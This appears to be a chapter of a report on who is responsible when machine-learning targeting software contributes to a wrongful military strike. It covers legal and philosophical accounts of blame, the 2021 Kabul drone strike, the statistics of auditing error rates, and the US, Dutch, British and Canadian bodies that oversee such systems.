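When every check fails and a strike kills the wrong people, "responsible" can mean several things. People or states are legally responsible if a court can punish them or order them to pay. An official is answerable if a superior or a parliament can demand an explanation and act on it. People are blamed when others think they did wrong, whether or not any institution agrees. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. Lord Carrington, for example, resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and an official inquiry later decided that the government did not deserve blame for the invasion.

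### One wrong strike

Suppose the invented agency's launcher model flags a truck on a farm track as a missile launcher. The truck is actually a well-drilling rig, which looks rather like a launcher from above because it carries its mast folded flat. An analyst confirms the match, and a commander orders a missile strike that kills six people.

| Person | What an inquiry finds | What the agency could fairly have required |
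|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labelled 30 drilling rigs as launchers, as the guide seemed to instruct | Follow the guide and report items that don't fit it |
| Official who defined the category | Wrote "long vehicle carrying a tube or mast" | Ask someone who knows the region what else fits |
| Supplier | Knew the model confused launchers with cranes, and mentioned it on page 40 of the manual | Warn the buyer where the buyer will see it |
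| Tester | Measured 5% false positives on images without any drilling rigs | State what the test images left out |
| Approving official | Accepted 5% for choosing sites to photograph again, but did not forbid other uses | Limit the approval in writing and check that units comply |
| Analyst | Spent four minutes on the flagged image and looked at nothing else | Seek other evidence, or report that there was no time |
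| Commander | Ordered the strike on one match, with a drone free to take another look | Do everything feasible to verify the target |

The annotator has the least to answer for, because she followed a rule and may not have known what the labels were for. The commander has the most, because he had the last chance to stop the strike and a legal duty to use it. The people between them are harder to judge. The tester's 5% figure was correct for the test images, and the official's approval made sense when the threshold was used to choose photographs. But it was nobody's job to notice that units were now using the same threshold to choose strikes.

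The supplier's warning could matter in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court largely protected military suppliers from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government did not. A contract can also make the buyer responsible for a task, as Palantir's Pentagon contracts reportedly do for data quality in Maven. Neither the legal protection nor such a contract helps the drilling crew unless someone in the agency reads the warning on page 40.

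### What the law requires

State responsibility is the easiest kind to establish. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. It also answers for contractors who exercise governmental authority or act under its direction. The articles do not generally require intent, but the state must have breached an obligation. The duty to verify a target covers only what is feasible, so an honest mistake after proper checks may not breach it. In the example, a breach is likely because the idle drone made further checks feasible. A state may also agree to pay compensation without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

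Under the command responsibility rule in the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, and an analyst who honestly mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher hasn't committed one. Prosecutors would therefore have to charge the commander over his own order.

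For that they would usually need to prove that he meant to attack civilians. The ICC statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake of fact can rule out both. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but not negligence. This is why it matters that the UN mission on Iran concluded that the failure to verify the Minab school "went beyond negligence", as the Los Angeles Times quoted it. (The United States is not a member of the ICC. Its own military law can punish negligent dereliction of duty, a much lower bar.)

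An accepted error rate fits these rules awkwardly. Suppose an official approves strikes on matches that are 99% likely to be right. He expects each strike to hit a valid target. Over 500 strikes, however, the chance of at least one wrong target is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%,

if the errors are independent. He knows almost for certain that his forces will attack someone by mistake, but not whom or when. The ICC statute defines knowledge to include awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which sounds close to his position. But the crimes in the statute concern particular attacks, and he had good reason to think each attack was lawful. A government that builds a motorway also knows that people will die on it.

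Recklessness suits the case better because it depends on whether the risk was justified. If another half-hour of checking would have raised accuracy from 99% to 99.8%, the expected number of wrong strikes would have fallen from five to one. An official who refused the half-hour without a good reason would look reckless, even though 99% sounds careful. A prosecutor would need records of the error rate the official accepted and the alternatives he turned down to argue this.

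### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that there may be nobody who deserves the blame for what a learning machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer answers for them if it doesn't. This arrangement no longer works when a machine keeps learning in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour.

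The launcher model does not learn in use, since its developers stopped training it before the test. But it is a neural network, and Matthias also points out that nobody can inspect such a network to see what it has learned. If the tester had included drilling rigs, the agency could have predicted roughly how often the model would flag them, though not that it would flag this particular truck.

Another of his examples is closer to the launcher model. The developers of a lung cancer classifier accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. He argues that the programmer is not responsible for those false alarms if people clearly knew the limits beforehand, because society chose to accept the risk. In a security agency, however, an official accepts the risk on society's behalf and can be asked to explain that decision.

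In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if the weapon's choices were its own. The officer who sent it accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery, but the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish him for its decisions. No one can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because we owe it to the people we kill in war that someone can answer for their deaths.

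His argument is about machines far more independent than the launcher model, and he accepts that existing weapons are still like artillery. But he thinks a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision, as when a pilot relies on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe. The analyst who confirmed the drilling rig was in a similar position.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls the position incoherent because it treats a machine as making real decisions without being responsible for them. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) think the crucial question is whether autonomous weapons distribute risk fairly, rather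 than who is responsible.

For decision support, the strongest reply seems to be the simplest one, that whoever chose to use the model is responsible for taking the risk, even though nobody chose this truck. If the approving official did not know about drilling rigs, he is at fault for not knowing, because he could have found out with a better test. A gap in responsibility remains for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed. Societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and a government could compensate the families without waiting to find a culprit.

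### The nearest operator

Elish (2019) worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. *Moral Crumple Zones* argues that in an automated system the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The designers of the control room had not given them a direct reading of the cooling water level.

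She found the same pattern in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but he did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had reportedly been streaming a television programme, so there was some basis for blaming her, but she was the only one to face a criminal charge.

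Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its maker. Elish writes that this was likely because the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had been at work for months before the public heard of the accidents.

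By this reasoning, the analyst in the example is very vulnerable to blame. His name is in the log, he had a button for rejecting the match, and reporters would learn about his four minutes well before anyone found the labelling guide. The reprimand recommended for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 also fits this pattern.

### Many small contributions

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, described a "problem of many hands" in computing. When many people contribute to a harm, it becomes hard to hold any of them to account. The series of small mistakes that reportedly led to the Minab strike is an example.

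The drilling-rig strike involves this problem in two forms. If either the analyst or the commander had done his job properly, the six people would probably have lived. Each can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the strike, but this excuses neither of them. The second form is in the labels. Suppose 40 annotators each labelled 30 rigs as launchers, making 1,200 wrong labels. Correcting any one annotator's 30 would hardly have changed the model's score for the truck, although together the 1,200 caused the model's mistake. An inquiry that looks only for the person whose error changed the outcome will therefore find nobody at this stage. It should instead examine the official who wrote the definition and the reviewers who passed the labels, because they controlled the whole set.

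### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021 a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The published findings describe human mistakes and do not mention machine learning.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla in its next attack. When one stopped at a compound linked to the group, a US team followed it for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, but the team came to see ordinary events as evidence. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, and the team saw one change hands. Men also loaded the boot with items that the team took for explosives.

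Senior officers defended the strike at first. A New York Times investigation then cast serious doubt on their account, and on 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, apologised. "I am fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome," he said in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021).

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then investigated and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of law. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he thought the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly tied to that house and that car. Support teams could add context only through a chat system. The team also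 missed a child at the compound who was visible on video two minutes before the launch.

In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said called the strike an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". He recommended no discipline but did not rule it out. "That is commander business," he said in Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked McKenzie and another general, Richard Clarke, for recommendations. Their recommendations all concerned procedure, and Austin approved them. In December his spokesman confirmed that nobody would face punishment, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*.

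Each step is defensible on its own, since an inspector should not take over a commander's role and a defence secretary may reasonably accept the advice of two senior generals. But McKenzie, who had called himself fully responsible, was one of the two generals whose advice settled whether anyone should face consequences.

A good argument for leniency is that people who fear punishment hide mistakes, which is why air accident investigators usually keep their work separate from blame. Said also stressed how little time the team had, although McKenzie had said it was "not a rushed strike". Eight hours is a long time to follow one car but a short one compared with the days that analysts usually spend studying a target. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA replied in *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) that "'Mistakes were made' is insufficient". The military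 does sometimes discipline people for honest errors. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military took administrative action against 16 personnel without charging any of them with a crime.

Leniency is easier to accept if outsiders can see that the procedures changed. In this case, most of the generals' recommendations were secret, as was all of Said's report except a one-page fact sheet. The New York Times later had to sue for 66 redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

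### Naming an owner

One remedy is to name the person responsible for each set of labels and each accepted error rate before anything goes wrong. Armed forces already do something similar for physical hazards. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a programme manager may accept a medium or low risk, but a more senior executive must accept a serious one and the service's top acquisition official a high one. Britain lost a Nimrod aircraft and its 14 crew over Afghanistan in 2006, and a review of the loss led the Ministry of Defence to make named officers personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate.

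For the launcher model, the owner of the labels would sign the definition, list the known lookalikes and approve any change. The owner of the error rate would sign an entry such as "5% false positives, this province only, for choosing sites to photograph, not for strikes, expires 1 March". That entry might have saved the drilling crew, and if not, it would at least have shown who exceeded its limits.

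Sparrow's argument suggests the objection that it is unfair to punish a person for events outside his control. The owner should therefore answer only for what he controls: the choice of the number, the evidence behind it and the checks on whether it still holds. He can vouch for the definition and for a random sample of labels, though not for each of a million labels. Elish's work suggests another danger, that an agency could name someone junior as the owner and create a new crumple zone. To prevent this, the owner must have the rank to change the definition or withdraw the system.

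Ownership could also distort the decision. An official who expects trouble only over wrongful strikes will want a high threshold, which would mean more missed launchers that nobody would trace back to him. He should have to report both kinds of error. Staff turnover is a harder problem, since officers often change jobs every two or three years and a label can last much longer, as the one at Minab did. Each new owner could re-check a sample of the labels before signing, although a busy one may sign without checking.

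The named owner of a decision may still face no consequences for it, as McKenzie's case shows. At a minimum, the owner should not advise on whether anyone should be disciplined for that decision.

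## Who can audit these systems, and what have they found?

Naming an owner for each label and error rate gives outsiders someone to question, but they also need records to check the answers. In an audit, someone who did not build or operate a system examines it, its records and how it is used. In the drilling-rig example, an auditor could have found the problem before the strike by comparing the labelling guide, the test images and the threshold that units were using. Someone who read only one of these would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

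### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor can check | In the drilling-rig case |
|---|---|---|
| Label definitions, with dated changes | Whether annotators, testers and users meant the same thing | "Long vehicle carrying a tube or mast" also describes a rig |
| Origin of the data | Who collected and labelled the images, where and when | Annotators labelled rigs as launchers |
| Test results by condition | Whether a good average hides a bad result somewhere | 5% false positives, with no rigs in the test images |
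| Thresholds | Whether a unit used a setting approved for another purpose | Approved for choosing photographs, used for strikes |
| Model versions | Which model produced an output | Whether an update made the confusion better or worse |
| Logs of outputs and human decisions | What the analyst saw and did | Four minutes on one image |
| A sample of cases the model did not flag | How many real matches it misses | Nobody had looked |

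An auditor needs the date of each change to a definition as much as the definition itself. If the agency drops towed launchers from the category in May and reports fewer misses in June, the model may be no better than before. The auditor must also be able to connect the records. If a log entry omits the model version, for example, she can't tell which images were used to train the model that produced the output.

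Storage costs don't justify failing to keep logs. Each entry could hold a one-megabyte image, the score, the threshold, the version and the analyst's decision. At 5,000 targets a day, the rate Manson reported for Maven, a year of entries would take up less than two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. There are far more images that a model does not flag, but an agency could keep a random one in every thousand of them.

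The Department of Defense already requires some of these records for the systems it buys. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, requires programmes to document the history, quality and limitations of their training data. Testers also need a set of test cases that shares nothing with the developers' data and that the developers never see. It must include unfamiliar examples, which might have revealed the problem with the drilling rigs. The manual also calls for tests of people and software working together.

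However, the December 2024 version of the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The department planned to add them once test methods matured. That version therefore covers a model that finds trucks in drone video but not a language model that summarises reports about them.

### When people check only the flagged cases

Agencies usually learn whether a model was right only in the cases they act on. Suppose software scores 10,000 vehicles approaching a checkpoint. Soldiers search the 200 with the highest scores and find weapons in 20, a success rate of 10%. That rate is impressive only if weapons were less common in the 9,800 vehicles that nobody searched.

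If one in ten of the 9,800 unsearched vehicles also carried weapons, the software did no better than chance, and 980 armed vehicles drove through. If only one in 1,000 did, the software's success rate was about 34 times that of a random search, and it missed about ten armed vehicles. The record of searches would be identical in both cases. In 2017 the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the "selective labels" problem, because human decisions determine which cases get a known outcome. The soldiers could tell the two cases apart by also searching some vehicles at random.

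The problem gets worse if developers retrain the model on those outcomes. Suppose the launcher model rarely flags launchers under camouflage nets. Analysts then seldom confirm one, so few such images enter the next training set and the new version misses them too. Its precision may even rise, because it trains on more images of the kinds of launcher it already recognised, and the model would then appear to the agency to improve with every version.

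When an analyst dismisses a correct flag from the model, usually nobody goes back to the site, so her mistake goes into the log as a false alarm by the model. An auditor therefore has to re-examine a sample of dismissed flags as well as a sample of images that the model never flagged.

### Three hundred cases without an error

How many cases must an auditor check? Say she draws 300 approved targets at random, investigates each one thoroughly and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is

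(1 − p)^300.

For an error rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, she sets the chance at 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

If an audit finds no errors in a sample of 300 cases, the error rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or more, fewer than one in 20 such samples would have no errors. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

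Finding no errors in 300 cases is useful, but it only supports an upper limit of just under 1% on the error rate. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in Iran, and an error rate at that limit would mean almost 130 mistakes. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no errors, which at half an hour each would increase the work from 150 hours to 1,500. If the auditor found one error in her 300 cases, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

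The limit also applies only to the mixture of cases she sampled. If 270 of the 300 targets were in open desert and 30 were in cities, finding no errors among the city targets supports only a limit of about 9.5% for cities. She would need 300 city targets to support the same 1% limit there. If the agency updated the model during the sampling period and she had 150 cases from each version, the limit for each version would be about 2%.

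If she misses half of the errors, the limit doubles. Checking targets against the database that supplied them, as reviewers did before the Belgrade embassy bombing, would find no errors whatever the true error rate was. The calculation does not apply if the command chooses which 300 files she sees.

Finding missed targets takes a much larger sample. In the earlier example, the "99% accurate" model left 989,902 images unflagged. If the auditor checked 300 of these and found no launchers, the result would still be consistent with almost 10,000 missed launchers, even though the province has only 100. To show that the model had missed fewer than 100, she would need to check about 30,000 images. At ten seconds each, that would take 83 hours. A staff of analysts could do that, but they would miss some launchers at that speed. A faster method is to sample most heavily from images that scored just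 below the threshold, where misses are most likely, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Who has access?

| Auditor or reviewer | Best access | Main limit | Can it force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testers | The model and its test data | May not see how units use it later | Usually no, but they can advise against fielding |
| Inspectors general | Department records, including secret ones | The defence secretary can block some inquiries | No |
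| GAO | Records across most of the government | Limited access to some intelligence files | No |
| Legislatures | Testimony and classified briefings | Few technical staff | Yes, through laws and budgets |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case | Someone has to bring the case or report the problem | Yes |
| Suppliers | The model and its development history | May not see classified results, and have a commercial interest | Partly, by changing the product |
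| Journalists | Sources and leaked documents | Cannot draw a random sample | No |

None of the organizations in the table has all the information an auditor needs. The supplier may know which training images it used but not what happened after a match, while the command knows about the match but may not have the training data.

The Defense Department's inspector general has a legal right to the department's records and can subpoena contractors. The defence secretary can block an inquiry to protect operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then notify Congress. In a 2022 report on Project Maven's contracts, the office found that the team had monitored its contractors but had not documented its process for doing so. The office did not measure how many of Maven's labels were right.

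The inspector general's later evaluation also concerned management. It examined how the Chief Digital and AI Office governs and buys AI, and the public copy is redacted. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies.

GAO can examine a single AI tool in more depth, as it did with a Department of Homeland Security cybersecurity tool that detects personal information. It checked the tool against 11 key practices from its AI audit framework, which covers systems from design to monitoring in use. According to OrangeSlices' *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, the department had fully implemented four of the practices and partly implemented five. It had not documented where the development data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable.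 An auditor who found the same gaps in a targeting model would have good reason to distrust its test results.

Courts can stop an agency, but they depend on someone telling them what its software does. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, that the NSA had been comparing incoming phone records every day with an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers. The agency had established the required suspicion for only 1,935 of them, or 11%. The court had first authorised the programme more than two and a half years earlier. After learning of the violation, it made the government seek its approval for individual searches.

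Journalists have uncovered much of what the public knows about Lavender, SKYNET and the Minab strike. But their sources decide what to disclose, so even good reporting can't establish how common an error is. Legislators can demand more, though they may have to wait, as they have for the Pentagon's unreleased report on Minab.

### GAO's review of ten Pentagon projects

The most recent broad review is GAO's report of 14 October 2026 on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary on a little-known news site, lists them as the five armed services, the DIA, the NGA, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries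 out multi-step tasks with some independence.

The survey compared the projects with the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets. Officials responsible for four projects said that none of their requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Officials for three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while those for the other seven said that someone would. Six teams had identified operational risks and four had not, which could mean that those four projects carry few risks or that nobody looked for them.

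Every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or had begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities such as reviews.

GAO also examined the Responsible AI Division, the central Pentagon office that is supposed to help. By February, the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The ten posts included an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire more people while the office was being restructured. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 lines of effort, and 29 of them (45%) were unfinished in April 2026, Military Times reported.

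The department's working council on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components said that during the gap they had faced problems that collaboration could have helped to solve. The council still has no charter that defines its duties or how often it must meet, so GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

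GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had implemented neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ. Eight days is too short to judge the response. GAO's older recommendations are a better guide. One of them, to set a timetable for identifying the department's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025, according to GAO.

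### What the survey can't show

GAO asked officials about requirements, risks and monitoring, but its survey did not measure error rates, because it did not run any model on test images or check the model's labels. A project could satisfy every tenet and still produce a model that gets most of its matches wrong, and a project with no requirements that match the tenets could have an accurate model, perhaps because its team wrote sensible requirements before the tenets existed or under other names.

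GAO chose which components to review and cautioned that its results, including the four projects out of ten that lacked such requirements, can't be generalised to the Pentagon as a whole. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Officials also told GAO that the department's count of 378 AI uses was probably too low.

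The survey is also fairly old. Officials answered it between 12 June and 14 August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy and the war in Iran, though GAO's descriptions of the projects include information up to March 2026. The seven who expected continuous monitoring were mostly making a prediction, which an auditor could check after deployment by asking to see the previous month's results.

The review is still useful evidence about whether anyone could detect inaccurate models. If an official does not know whether monitoring will happen, probably nobody has assigned the job yet. A small sample is enough to show that such gaps exist, and the components had described these projects to Congress's auditor.

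### Secrecy, proprietary models and scarce expertise

Some secrecy is justified. If the Pentagon announced that a model finds only 30% of vehicles in jungle, an enemy would know to hide vehicles there. But an agency can give results to cleared auditors without publishing them, and secrecy often hinders oversight even inside the department. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, which hold many of the uses that most need checking. The Defense Department is also exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other US agencies must compile, as GAO notes, so outsiders don't even have a list of uses to ask about.

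Proprietary software can also be hard to examine. An Air Force respondent told GAO that the data, algorithms and other characteristics of suppliers' models were not transparent. Suppliers have legitimate reasons to protect their methods, but the department can bargain for access before it signs a contract, when it has the most influence. In a separate review, department officials told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from AI contracts because no policy required it. Without those lessons, which could include useful terms on data rights and testing, each new contracting team may have to learn from its own mistakes to ask for training records.

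An auditor can work around some of this secrecy by running the model on 3,000 test images and counting its mistakes, which she can do without seeing its internal numbers. She needs those numbers, or at least the training data, to work out why the model makes those mistakes and whether a retrained version has fixed them. If a supplier refuses to give access to the model, the agency can still require it to run a frozen copy on images the supplier has never seen.

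Expertise is scarce among the auditors too. GAO plans to prioritize AI oversight from 2027 to 2032 and to hire AI specialists faster, according to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. It has also lost many people from its IT unit. An office short of experts can review governance documents across a whole department more easily than it can test a neural network.

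### The Pentagon's operational test office

In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief tester. Its staff approve test plans, watch tests and report on the results, while the military services run most of the tests. The office issued the manual on testing AI in December 2024.

Less than six months later, on 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that was redundant or not required by law. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that about 106 of the 126 posts had been filled. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

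| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

The later figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), whose table of posts for May 2025 adds up to 89 instead of 126, probably because it omits two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. The office removed programmes from the list for several reasons, including cancellations, mergers and completed tests, so the cuts do not account for the whole fall. But the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about two to almost four. The posts include administrative staff, so each expert's share was larger.

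One of the abolished directorates handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It had sponsored research on testing AI, including *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024). The manual remained in force, but the office lost a unit that had been developing methods to go with it.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, some outside their expertise. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they have less space where they can handle classified information. They also feared that the services could use a fast acquisition route, the middle tier, to avoid operational tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to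 expand that work.

GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a fielded system in which this had happened, but that is weak reassurance because the office that would normally document shortfalls has shrunk. Defenders of the cuts reasonably argue that testing takes time and that a late weapon can also lead to deaths. Hegseth said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". For targeting software, the two risks are harder to separate because errors that testers miss will reach analysts or commanders in operations.

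The public can now see less of the office's work, too. In 2026 it put its annual reports, including some that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the reports help ensure the department fixes serious defects.

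The official's concern makes more sense for new reports than for old ones. An adversary who wanted the old reports has had years to copy them, and the watchdog group POGO has put an archive online (POGO, 2026). For future reports, the department could publish the main findings and restrict the details that would help an adversary.

### Who oversees the intelligence agencies?

Many of the labels and scores in this field come from phone records, passenger data and intercepted messages. Intelligence agencies hold most of that material, and they have their own overseers. In the United States, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada, some oversight bodies approve certain kinds of surveillance before it begins, and others review it afterwards.

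| Country | Approval beforehand | Review afterwards | What agencies must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for some surveillance | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for counterterrorism | The court's orders |
| Netherlands | Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) | Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) | The TIB's refusals, the CTIVD's rulings on complaints and some of its other orders |
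| Britain | Judicial commissioners | Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) and a tribunal | The commissioners' refusals and the tribunal's orders |
| Canada | Intelligence Commissioner and Federal Court, for some activities | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | The commissioner's and the court's decisions |

### The US privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and a right to see agencies' records, including secret ones, but it can only recommend changes. In 2014 it reviewed the NSA programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk and traced chains of calls from suspicious numbers. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A majority also concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should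 end. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

That was an unusually direct audit of results, in which the board asked what the analysis had achieved and examined the cases that officials offered as successes. But Travis LeBlanc, then a member, complained in 2021 that the board's review of XKEYSCORE, an NSA search tool, had neglected machine learning.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, including LeBlanc. That left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum. Without a quorum it can't begin new reviews or issue reports as a board, though its staff can continue some existing work. The board does not seem to have regained a quorum by early December 2026.

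LeBlanc and another of the three, Edward Felten, sued. The president gave no cause for dismissing them (James 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). A federal appeals court heard the case in November 2026, after the Supreme Court had ruled in Slaughter on the president's power to remove agency heads (Birle 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it took the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a key clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

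A president who can dismiss the board's members at will can also choose whether the board functions. Even if the members win, the board's advice will not bind the agencies.

### The Netherlands, Britain and Canada

Dutch overseers have stronger powers than those in the other three countries. The TIB checks the minister's permission before the intelligence services use their most intrusive methods, and the services may not proceed if the TIB finds the permission unlawful. The CTIVD, which reviews operations afterwards, has direct access to the services' systems. Most of its review reports are advisory, but its complaints department can issue binding orders. Since July 2024, a temporary law has also let the CTIVD halt some ongoing operations, subject to appeal.

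In June 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the complaints department found that the services had kept five bulk datasets for too long. It issued a binding order to delete the data, most of which concerned people of no interest to the services. Earlier that year, the CTIVD had examined automated tools for searching open sources and reported that the law provided too few safeguards for tools that can draw on very large collections of personal data. That finding concerned automated analysis more directly than the deletion order did, but it was non-binding advice to ministers and parliament.

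Dutch law also forbids the services from acting against a person based solely on the results of automated data analysis. An auditor would still have to find out whether officers considered anything beyond the records used to produce the score.

In Britain, a minister's warrant for intercepting communications normally needs a judicial commissioner's approval before it takes effect. Inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) then check how agencies use their powers, with help from a panel of technology advisers. Officials must give the inspectors the information they need. The inspectors' recommendations are not generally binding, but agencies have a strong reason to follow them because the commissioners can refuse to approve their next warrant.

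In 2019 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had held intercepted data without the safeguards the law required. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully from late 2014 to 2019, but it did not quash the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data. The case did not concern automated analysis, though it is relevant to any model trained on such data. The commissioner's office does not seem to have published an error rate for an automated intelligence tool.

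Canada offers the closest example of an audit of software that flags people as possible threats. NSIRA can see almost any information held by the agencies it reviews, apart from cabinet secrets. In a report released in 2022, it examined how the border agency selects air passengers for closer checks. Software compares passenger data with "scenarios", which are combinations of traits and travel patterns that officials associate with a threat. NSIRA found that the border agency had not documented its practices well enough for anyone to verify whether all of its decisions followed the rules. The agency also had not consistently shown a good reason for linking these traits and patterns to a threat, which created a risk of discrimination. The border agency did not have to accept NSIRA's recommendations.

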